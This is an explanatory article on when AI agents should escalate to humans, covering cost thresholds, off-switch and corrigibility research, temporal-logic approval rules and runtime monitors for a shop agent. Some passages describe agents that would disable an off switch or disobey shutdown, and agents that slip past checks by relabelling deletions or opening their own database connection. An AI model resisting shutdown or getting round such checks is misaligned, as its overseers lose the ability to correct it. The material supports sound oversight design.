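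The promise holds only if new tasks resemble the practice tasks and the person chooses the right option when asked. A model update, a new kind of request or an attacker's message can void it by making new tasks different. The 90% is also an average over all tasks. If nine-tenths of the shop's tasks are code edits and the rest are database queries, the correct option could be above the cut-off in 98% of the edits and only 18% of the queries, and the average would still be 90%. The system also doesn't check whether an action is permitted, so if deleting an account is the only option above the cut-off, it doesn't ask the person.

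### What language models do when they can escalate

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how language models make this choice. Their version of the cost rule assumes that escalating always yields the right answer (*d* = 1), so the best threshold is 1 − *c*/*w*. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more.

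The researchers asked eight models from four families to predict decisions from large datasets of human behaviour: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. In every task, the model made a prediction, was shown that prediction, and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. The usual prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint gave every model the same outside figure for *p*, so the researchers could study the decision to escalate separately from the model's estimate of its own accuracy. A side experiment used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the six models tested in it escalated between 68% and 98% of cases when given a hint.

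They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate more than half of the time even with a perfect predictor. If these thresholds were deliberate, they would correspond to weighting an error about twice as heavily as a question for GPT-5-mini and about eleven times as heavily for GPT-5-nano, compared with forty times for the shop.

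Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but the larger of the two GPT-5 models was less cautious. These estimates are rough because the researchers fitted straight lines to curves that sometimes went up and down. Still, a gap of 38 points between two models from one developer is hard to explain by the fitting. An owner who swaps one model for another may therefore get a very different number of questions with the same instructions.

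To find out what the models assumed about their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and calculated which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. Judged by this implied accuracy, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a true 78%. But in individual conditions its implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. An owner who checked only the average could miss the errors that matter for their use. The method assumes that a model escalates by the same rule with and without a hint. If removing the hint itself makes a model more cautious, the implied accuracy will understate the model's confidence.

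The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour of two models by telling them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the ideal threshold for answering alone. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint about accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
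| Plus extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost, without reasoning, improved GPT-5-mini's result by eleven points and had almost no effect on Qwen's, although the paper's introduction claims that it has no effect by itself. Reasoning alone did not improve Qwen's escalation choices, because its predictions improved but it escalated less. Both models did best when they were told the cost and could reason about it.

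Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked even better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. After fine-tuning, the model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training examples. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. At the cost ratio of four, it made the right choice in only 48% to 68% of cases without the hint.

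Training can teach a model to apply the cost rule, but the shop agent has no reliable *p* for its next edit. The owner would have to estimate it from records of how often similar edits were wrong. The result is also limited because the tests used yes-or-no predictions and none of the eight models is among the strongest available now. Newer models may have better or worse thresholds, so someone has to measure those thresholds before relying on them.

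### The off-switch game

So far, the agent asks because somebody gave it a rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores whether an agent could have its own reason to let a person stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

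Suppose the shop agent could launch a new checkout page that is worth either +10 or −20 to the owner. Only she knows which. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent gives +10 a 60% chance, launching has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the agent asks first and the owner never errs, she allows the launch only when it is worth +10, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

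If launching has a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −20, its expected value is 9 − 2 = 7. Asking an infallible owner first raises that to 9, because she blocks only the bad launches. If she errs at rate *e*, blocking some good launches and allowing some bad ones, the expected value of asking is 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*. Asking is then better than launching without asking only if *e* is below about 0.18.

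| Chance of +10 | Act | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs at rate *e* | Asking wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* < 0.43 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 9 − 11*e* | *e* < 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | *e* < 0.02 |

(In the top row, asking has to beat switching off, which is worth more than acting.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting for her answer is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If she stops the launch, the agent learns that the launch would have hurt her, so an agent whose goal is her benefit has no reason to resist. The argument fails if the agent regards her answer as random, because waiting then can't beat the better of acting and switching off.

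Asking at 90% gains the agent 2, the same figure the cost rule gives for a 10% chance of losing 20. Unlike the cost rule, the game treats questions as free. If asking cost more than 2, the agent would do better to launch without asking, even if the owner were infallible. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results depend on free feedback.

### When the reason to defer disappears

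One objection is that, as the table shows, the agent tolerates less error from the person as it becomes more certain. At 99% certainty, she may be wrong only about twice in a hundred times. A completely certain agent gains nothing from asking, and does worse by asking if she ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and defend it in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

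A designer can't fix this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because an agent with no idea what the owner wants can't choose useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value of its work, especially when it had many options.

Certainty is worse when the agent is certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases where a programmer's mistake in the reward model removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants by observing her. For example, the shop agent's model of the owner might cover sales and page speed but omit customers' privacy. The agent could then be sure that publishing customers'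 order histories would please her. If she told it to stop, it could explain her objection only as a mistake, so it would have no reason to obey.

Carey suggests making obedience depend on less than the whole reward model being right, for example on one small, verified module for shutdown commands. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can always do better than one that follows the orders literally. But this advantage shrinks if the robot is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. Milli and colleagues propose that robots look for signs that their model is wrong, and lean towards obedience.

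Even a correct model and a perfectly rational person may not be enough, if the agent knows something that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an example about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

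| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user must decide without knowing which version the code is for. Approving is worth −1 on average if she has version 1.0 and +2 if she has version 2.0, so she approves only on version 2.0, and the pair earn 1 on average. If the agent instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, they earn 7/4 on average. So when the user controls only the switch, the best policy includes sometimes acting without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational.

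In this example, if every request states which version the code is for, she approves exactly the two good combinations, and always asking earns 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can safely leave every decision to the person. This is a good argument for including the agent's evidence in approval requests, along with the proposed command. In some of their games, however, the agent defers less when the person learns only a little more, or when the two can exchange only short messages.

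*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that a preference-learning agent will respect shutdown if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The first fails if the owner sometimes panics, and the second fails if the owner has just taken a phone call from a customer that the agent doesn't know about.

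### Making deference part of the design

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) answers the problem of certainty by making deference valuable in itself. (A corrigible agent is willing to let people correct or stop it.) The agent adds up five scores, which reward, from most to least weight, waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to wait. For example, if deference has a weight of 110, waiting scores +110 and acting alone scores −110. A checkout page worth between −20 and +10 can't close that gap of 220. The agent waits even if it is certain, and even if the person is often wrong.

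The drawback is that the agent waits before every action. If it makes 300 tool calls in a night and each question costs $5, the owner pays $1,500 and cannot sleep. Nayebi shows how an agent could come to value asking, but this leaves open when asking is worthwhile. Nayebi also proves that a fully deferential agent can still do net harm, and rules this out only when the person stops every action that, given what she knows, looks worse than shutting down.

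Nayebi also covers agents that learn the five scores imperfectly. In a single step, the chance of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. The theorem for many steps is much harder to satisfy, because it requires safety margins above a level that rises with the weight the agent gives to the future. Under the paper's definitions, this is possible only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which is unlikely for an agent that has to plan a night's work.

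In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) try to get an agent to ask only when it should. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting where it would otherwise have asked, the person is no worse off.

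The proof requires two assumptions. The game must have a potential function, a quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when only that player changes behaviour. The person must also not benefit separately from being asked more often. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the potential function rises by the same amount. The person's payoff is that function plus a private part, which by assumption doesn't fall, so she can't end up worse off.

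The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, which makes the theorem true almost by definition. Its usefulness then depends on whether the reward is right. In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, the penalty is 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. By the cost rule, asking is better for a single step when the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. But the designer has to list the unsafe actions in advance, so Carey's objection applies here too. If a harm is missing from the list, the agent gets no penalty for it and has no reason to ask about it.

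The guarantee also weakens quickly when the two rewards differ. If each player has a private stake of up to 0.1 points per step and the future counts almost as much as the present (a discount factor of 0.99), the theorem guarantees only that the person loses no more than 40 points when the agent stops asking at one state. That limit is nearly the full penalty for an unsafe action, even though the disagreement at each step is no larger than the penalty for asking one question. The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

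In the experiments, the players learned to ask selectively. The first experiment used a grid where the designers had added lava to the agent's usual route after training it. The person could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only pick a safe move at random. After further training, the agent reached the goal without touching lava, and both players intervened in about 28% of steps, down from about half. The second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

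Those figures come from a favourable case, because a second language model played the human and its oversight always prevented the unsafe outcome, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. Overman and Bayati also assume the person can't stop an agent that doesn't ask, because they want to study the agent's incentives alone. The shop owner doesn't have to accept that condition, since her harness can block every action that needs permission, whatever the agent expects to gain from it. The agent then decides only when to ask about work it is already allowed to do.

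## Writing the rules so that a machine can check them

The harness can hold back an unapproved deletion only if it can determine from the trace whether the owner approved it. The rule "Never delete live customer data without my approval" doesn't specify whether one approval covers one deletion or every later deletion of the same account. The writer must choose one of these meanings to express the rule in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

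### Facts and operators

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs that run indefinitely. An agent's trace ends, so the shop's rules use a version for finite traces.

The logic treats the trace as numbered steps, with one event at each. The basic statements are facts about a single step. For example, `delete(41)` is true at a step where the agent deletes customer account 41 and false at every other step, and `approve(41)` is true where the owner approves that deletion. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine facts in the usual way, and an arrow means "if ... then". Four operators link a step to the steps around it:

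| Operator | True at a step when |
|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p is true at this step and at every later one |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true at this step or at some later one |
| Y p ("previously") | there is a step just before this one, and p was true there |
| p S q ("since") | q was true at this step or an earlier one, and p has been true at every step after that |

A trace obeys a rule if the rule is true at the first step. Most rules therefore begin with G, which applies them to every step. In the shop's rules, x stands for any account, and the harness checks each rule separately for every account that appears in the trace.

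### Safety, liveness and deadlines

"The agent never deletes an account without approval" is a safety property because a violation happens at a specific step. Once the agent deletes an account without approval, nothing it does later can make the trace compliant.

"Somebody eventually answers every question" is a liveness property. In symbols, it is G(ask(q) → F answer(q)), where q stands for any question. If the agent asked at 3:00 a.m. and nobody has answered by 9:00, the trace doesn't violate the rule, because the answer could still come at 9:01.

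A liveness rule can be given a verdict on a finite trace only after the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) sort rules on this basis in *AgentLTL*, a language for temporal rules about agents. Their software checks a rule before each tool call if an unfinished trace can permanently violate it, and checks the other rules after the run. An auditor can use a verdict given then, but it comes too late to help an owner whose agent has waited all night.

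A deadline turns the liveness rule into a safety rule, because "Somebody answers within 30 minutes" is violated at a definite moment, when 30 minutes have passed without an answer. The harness still can't make the owner answer, so it could only record that she was late. It is more useful to require the harness to switch the agent to HALT when the time runs out, which it can do itself.

Some requirements can't be written as rules about a single trace. Suppose the owner wants the agent's public release notes not to depend on customers' data. Testing this would require comparing two runs that differ only in that data, so no single trace can show a violation. Such requirements are known as hyperproperties, and Elkoussy and Perez say their language cannot express them.

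### The shop agent's three rules

#### No deletion without approval of that item

The owner's first draft might be:

```
G( delete(x) → O approve(x) )
```

O ("once") means "at this step or an earlier one". The draft ties each approval to an account, so the owner's approval for account 41 doesn't let the agent delete account 52. But the approval never expires. Suppose the agent deletes account 41 with the owner's approval, the customer complains, and the owner has the agent restore the account from a backup. A week later, the agent mistakes the account for a duplicate and deletes it again. The draft allows this because the owner approved the first deletion.

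The repaired rule requires an approval that no deletion has used up:

```
G( delete(x) → Y( not delete(x) S approve(x) ) )
```

The part inside Y is true if the owner has approved the deletion and the agent has not deleted the account since. Y applies that test to the step before the deletion. Without Y, the rule would forbid even an approved deletion, because `not delete(x)` is false at the moment the agent deletes x.

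Here are both versions on one short trace about account 41:

| Step | Event | `O approve(41)` | `not delete(41) S approve(41)` | The same, one step earlier | First draft | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner approves the deletion | true | true | false | | |
| 2 | Agent deletes the account | true | false | true | allows | allows |
| 3 | Agent restores the account | true | false | false | | |
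| 4 | Agent deletes it again | true | false | false | allows | forbids |
| 5 | Owner approves a new deletion | true | true | false | | |
| 6 | Agent deletes the account | true | false | true | allows | allows |

The first draft depends on the third column, which stays true after step 1. The repaired rule depends on the fifth column, which is false at step 4 because the deletion at step 2 used up the approval. The trace breaks the repaired rule because G requires every step to comply, and the new approval at step 5 comes too late to cover step 4.

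The harness can check this without rereading the trace by keeping one yes-or-no value per account, which it sets to yes when the owner approves a deletion and to no when the agent deletes. This also keeps approvals from accumulating, so if the owner approves the same deletion twice by mistake, the agent may still delete only once.

She also has to decide whether `delete(41)` means an attempted deletion or a successful one. If it means an attempt, a database error uses up her approval and the agent has to ask again. If it means a success, the agent can retry, but the harness may treat a successful deletion as failed because the database's confirmation got lost.

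#### No action on a question while its answer is pending

```
pending(q)  =  not answer(q) S ask(q)

G( act(q) → not pending(q) )
```

A question is pending if the agent has asked it and nobody has answered since. `act(q)` is true when the agent takes an action that question `q` is about. For example, if the agent has asked which tax rate applies to gift cards, it may keep repairing the search page, but it can't edit the gift-card calculation until the answer arrives. This rule doesn't need Y, because taking such an action neither asks nor answers the question.

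The rule is weak on its own because it no longer applies once the owner answers the pending question, even if she says no. For deletions, the approval rule still blocks the agent after a refusal, because a refusal doesn't make `approve(x)` true. The owner needs a similar approval rule for other actions she can refuse.

#### HALT if no answer comes in 30 minutes

The owner has found twenty minutes too short and now allows thirty:

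```
overdue(q)  =  not answer(q) S≥30 ask(q)

G( overdue(q) → halted )
```

The operator S≥30 is a timed version of "since". Here it holds when the agent asked the question at least 30 minutes ago and has had no answer since. If the agent asks at 3:00 and the owner doesn't answer, `overdue(q)` becomes true at 3:30, and the agent must be in HALT at that same step. If a power cut ends the trace at 3:12, the trace contains no violation.

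For this to work, the trace must record the time, and the harness must add a step every minute even when nothing happens. Otherwise, a waiting agent would produce no new steps, and nothing would trigger the harness to check the rule.

Raising the mode at 7:00 without answering the old question breaks the rule, because the question is still overdue and the agent is no longer in HALT. The owner may like this, since it makes her deal with the question first. If she doesn't, she can add a separate fact for questions she has withdrawn. She shouldn't record a withdrawal as an answer, because the rule on pending questions would then let the agent act.

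### What current languages can express

Several research groups have built languages for such rules, and they handle the one-approval problem differently.

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, has the simplest rules. Each one specifies a triggering action, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing system called *VIGIL*, object that rules of this type check each call separately and can't take earlier events into account. An AgentSpec rule could probably still enforce the deletion rule by checking a record of unused approvals kept by other software, but the difficult part, keeping that record, would then happen outside AgentSpec.

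AgentLTL has temporal operators and can check a formula against the whole trace so far plus the proposed call. However, its ready-made "before" test compares only the first approval with the first deletion, so it has the same fault as the owner's first draft. The test is also false if either event is missing, so on its own it would count a night without deletions as a violation. The language has no "previously" or "since", but users can add their own test functions. Temporal logic can also express the repaired rule with forward-looking operators, by requiring that the agent delete nothing until it gets an approval, both at the start and again after each deletion.

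VIGIL can require that one action come before another, but any earlier match satisfies the rule, so one approval would again cover repeated deletions. It can also forbid an action after a trigger until another event occurs. The owner could combine the two kinds of rule to require an approval before any deletion and forbid another deletion until there is a new approval. But a variable in VIGIL links only two events, and the second rule involves three, so she would apparently need a copy of that rule for each account.

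*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses first-order logic, which has "for every" and "there exists" and can compare the arguments of different calls. One of its airline rules is that every cancellation must follow a check of the same reservation that returned "not flown". An old check satisfies this rule too, even if the plane has taken off since. First-order logic can also express the stricter version, which for the shop would require every deletion to follow an approval for the same account, with no other deletion of that account in between.

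Prifti and colleagues get the same effect without a formula. In their protocol language, programs called validators check a task and issue a token that the agent can't forge. Each token can start one task once, so the agent can't reuse an approval. If any validator reports a "blocker", no token is issued and only a person can decide what happens next. The language also forbids different modes from sharing tools, which wouldn't suit the shop. Its checker would reject the owner's table because each mode there includes everything the lower modes permit.

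#### How they reach a verdict

VIGIL checks traces with Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It first turns the trace into facts, such as "event 4 is a deletion of account 41" and "event 1 comes before event 4". It then adds the rule as a condition on each event and uses Z3 to check whether the facts and conditions are compatible. If they aren't, the trace breaks the rule, and the smallest set of conflicting conditions shows which event is at fault. The trace has to be complete, because VIGIL assumes that anything missing from it did not happen.

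Evaluating the formula directly on a single recorded trace would give the same verdict, so the solver mainly helps there by locating the fault. Automated proof is more useful in Soteria, a system by He and colleagues in which the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. A verification program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. This lets Soteria check some liveness rules in advance, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. If Dafny can't prove the plan correct, or the agent departs from it, a monitor still checks each call.

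#### Results

| Language | Test setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Agents that write and run code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions |
| AgentLTL | Seven models following 12 procedures with artificial arithmetic tools | Checks before each call raised compliance for five of the seven |
| VIGIL | 152 agent runs labelled as compliant or not | Detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct |
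| Soteria | 207 tasks in airline service, retail and computer work, with four models | No violations of its rules; other methods kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations |
| Prifti and colleagues' protocol | Up to 191 bug repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified | Solved 14 to 22 percentage points more when software ran the procedure; no gain from the same procedure as written instructions |

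The AgentSpec figure comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). AgentSpec did worse when He and colleagues ran it on their airline tasks, with 62% to 86% of tasks free of violations, depending on the model. The tasks were different and a rival group wrote the rules, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the first doesn't carry over to other settings.

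Soteria's perfect score shows that its monitor works, but it provides little evidence about whether the formulas capture the airline's policy. The evaluation counted only breaches of the formulas that the monitor enforced, so any working monitor would score 100%.

AgentLTL's tests give a reason to write rules about the order of tool calls. Without enforcement, the models passed 86% to 98% of the checks on how often they called each tool, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the rates may differ in real work.

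VIGIL's solver makes no errors on the formulas and facts it receives, so the missed violations and false alarms must come from the rules, from the way VIGIL turned commands into facts, or from the labels used to score it.

### Who decides whether a fact is true

All these methods assume that something has already marked each step with the right facts. For the shop agent, that means deciding which tool calls count as `delete(x)` and which account x is.

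Suppose the harness counts a command as a deletion only if it begins with the database keyword `DELETE`. The agent, trying to tidy up, runs an `UPDATE` command that replaces the name, address and email in account 41 with blanks. No step in the trace counts as a deletion, so the deletion rule is true at every step. The harness can therefore produce a valid proof that the agent never deleted customer data without approval, even though the agent erased this customer's data.

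Even an undisguised `DELETE` can be hard to label. A command to delete all accounts with no orders since 2020 doesn't list the accounts, so the harness must first look up which ones it would affect. The command also deletes those customers' older orders, without specifying them, if the database is set up to remove orders along with accounts.

Terms such as "irreversible" and "within the task" are even harder for a machine to check. A deletion may be reversible only if last night's backup worked, and the trace may not show that. Whether an action is within the task depends on what the owner meant by her request. Another language model can judge this, but the formal rule is then only as reliable as that model's judgement.

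An answer can also pass a rule without having the property the rule is meant to check. Elkoussy and Perez tried to detect answers that an agent had made up or remembered from training by testing whether every name, path or number in the answer had appeared in some tool's output. When they told the agents to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of these were refusals, which contained nothing to check. A file name can also appear in a tool's output without supporting what the answer claims about it. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers, while a language model that judged whether the evidence supported each claim passed 6.4%.

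*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) treats labeling as a central obstacle, because attaching labels by hand is expensive and inferring them with software is unreliable. In its example, a calendar agent finds that a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to a colleague. A rule against sending private data to other people would prevent this only if something had marked the appointment's title as private.

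Doshi and colleagues propose changing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its labels for tools are currently few and optional. Under the proposal, every tool would need labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. If a label was "unsure", the agent would need the user's confirmation. They tested this only in a formal model, using a program that searches every possible trace up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule events and email the participants.

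The "unsure" label is a good idea because it sends doubtful cases to a person instead of forcing a guess. But a labelling model that is confidently wrong about account 41 won't apply it. Doshi and colleagues also point out that labels from an open market of tools would need their own check, such as certification.

### When the translation changes the meaning

Few shop owners write temporal logic, so many will ask a language model to translate their instructions. A model could turn "every deletion of an account needs an approval" into G(delete(x) → F approve(x)). Although this formula is well formed and sounds right when read aloud, it lets the agent delete the account as long as the owner approves afterwards, because F means "now or at some later time".

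Dantas and colleagues regard this step as the field's main bottleneck. They searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and included 38 studies. In the studies on temporal logic, leading models wrote grammatically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the formulas meant what people intended.

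The Planetarium benchmark tests whether models preserve meaning when they translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem states the starting situation and the goal for a planning program. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid, but only 24.8% had the same meaning as the correct version. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

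These numbers don't measure the error rate for the shop's rules, because the benchmark tests planning problems rather than permissions. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and newer models may do much better. Even with a newer model, though, a formula that passes the grammar checker may still have the wrong meaning. In this benchmark, the share of formulas that were valid was as much as about 70 percentage points higher than the share that had the right meaning.

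Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven claims got the lowest rating, Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the translation figure, the claim that runtime rules achieve full compliance in narrow settings, and a finding about what happens to tasks after the harness blocks unsafe actions. The other two claims were rated Moderate. These ratings may be too high, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High and then lowered it, while GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

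Only one person selected the studies for the review. When three of the review's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they largely agreed on which papers to include, but the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten older papers that the first search had missed and that all three would have included. The review is therefore a reasonable guide to how little evidence there is, but it does not list all of it.

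### Reducing the errors

The owner can avoid much of the labelling problem by writing narrower rules. She can list the commands that need approval instead of forbidding "irreversible" actions. She can also replace the agent's general database access with a tool called `delete_account`, which accepts one account number at a time. A deletion is then any call to that tool, and the argument identifies the account. If the harness refuses every database command it doesn't recognise, a command she forgot to list will be blocked, which may be inconvenient but won't lose a customer's data. Doshi and colleagues similarly favour agents built for one task, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do. These restrictions also prevent the shop agent from making unusual corrections that nobody built a tool for.

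People can also review the formulas. He and his colleagues had a language model draft the rules for their three benchmarks, then checked the drafts by hand and went through each policy clause by clause to find missing rules. This took a few hours per benchmark, which most companies could manage, and produced between 24 and 41 formulas for each. When they audited the results later, they still found wrong and missing rules. These reviewers were experts in formal verification, so the shop owner would probably catch fewer errors.

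She can do something easier, which is to judge example traces. She doesn't need to read the formula to say whether the agent should have been allowed to do what it did. A program then compares her verdicts with those of the formula:

| Trace | Owner | Mistranslation with F | First draft | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 41, delete 41 | allow | forbid (wrong) | allow | allow |
| Delete 41, approve 41 | forbid | allow (wrong) | forbid | forbid |
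| Approve 52, delete 41 | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Approve 41, delete 41, restore 41, delete 41 | forbid | forbid | allow (wrong) | forbid |
| Approve 41, withdraw the approval, delete 41 | forbid | forbid | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) |

The first two traces expose the mistranslation, and the fourth exposes the reusable approval. The last one exposes a fault in the repaired rule as well. If the owner approves a deletion and then changes her mind, the agent may still go ahead, because the formula doesn't mention withdrawals. She can add them:

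```
G( delete(x) → Y( (not delete(x) and not withdraw(x)) S approve(x) ) )
```

This version matches her judgment on all five traces. It would still miss the blanked-out account, because these traces start from facts somebody has already labelled. To catch that mistake, her examples must include the raw database commands and run through the same labelling software the harness uses. Even then, they cover only situations somebody has thought of, so she should add a new trace whenever the agent does something the formulas allowed but she would have refused.

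## Enforcing modes and approvals while the agent runs

The deletion rule protects the shop's customers only if the monitor checks each tool call before it reaches the database. The monitor can let a call through, block it, change it, or hold it while the owner decides.

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three requirements for such a component. Every access must go through it, the programs it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check completely. The shop's monitor fails the first requirement if the agent holds the database password, because a script the agent writes could then open its own connection. The owner should give the password only to the monitor, which connects to the database on the agent's behalf. She should also keep the monitor's code and settings under an account that the agent can't use.

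A monitor also has to act early enough. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists seven points at which software can step in, from the agent's first plan to the final log entry. Blocking is enough only until just before a tool call leaves the system. After that, somebody has to reverse the action, which is impossible for a sent email. Tallam's design also "fails closed", meaning that an action doesn't go ahead if a system that must enforce a decision about it can't do so. In the shop, a deletion would wait whenever the monitor couldn't read its record of approvals. Tallam argues for these properties but doesn't prove them formally.

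### What stopping an agent can achieve

In 2000, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violation can be identified at a specific step.

Suppose a monitor stops every run that would break a rule and leaves all other runs alone. When it stops a run, it has seen only the steps so far, so it would also stop any other run that began the same way. If any of those runs would have obeyed the rule, the monitor would be wrong to stop it. Every run that breaks the rule must therefore reach a step after which no continuation can obey the rule, which makes the rule a safety property.

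A monitor can't enforce every safety property. The owner's 30-minute deadline for answering is a safety property, but a monitor can't make her answer. A monitor also can't enforce a rule about events it never observes.

One rule is that whenever the agent takes the shop offline, the shop must eventually reopen. A monitor that can only stop the agent could guarantee a violation by stopping it while the shop is closed. If the monitor can also add actions, it can run the reopening command itself, as the shop's harness does when it enters HALT.

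Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor able to drop and insert actions can hold back a series of actions until the whole series is acceptable, then release it. Suppose every refund must have an entry in the shop's accounts. The monitor holds the refund until the agent submits the entry, then sends both. A monitor that could only stop the agent would have to block every refund whose entry wasn't already in the accounts, because the run might end before the agent added it.

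This works only if the agent can finish the job without the results of the actions on hold. If the entry has to include the bank's reference number for the refund, the agent can't write the entry until the refund has gone through, and the job never finishes.

Changing an action can mislead the agent about what it did. In Tallam's example, the monitor replaces a sensitive identifier in a tool call with a harmless token, and the agent continues as if it had sent the changed version. That seems fine for a token, but other changes can affect the result. Suppose the shop's monitor limits every deletion to 100 rows. The agent asks to delete 400 expired discount codes, gets no error, and reports that they are all gone, though 300 remain. The monitor should tell the agent about any change and record both versions. If the owner had approved the original action, the monitor should ask her to approve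 the changed one.

### One escalation from start to finish

Tallam lists "escalate" as one of six ways to interrupt an agent. The system registers the decision with a higher authority and suspends the agent until that authority responds. The authority can be another agent, though in the shop it has to be a person.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a full protocol for such requests. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The organisation has not adopted it as a standard, and the text is still changing. One version lacked several sections, including the one on timeouts, and the next version restored them.

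Suppose that at 3:00 a.m. the shop agent decides that account 41 duplicates another account and calls `delete_account(41)`.

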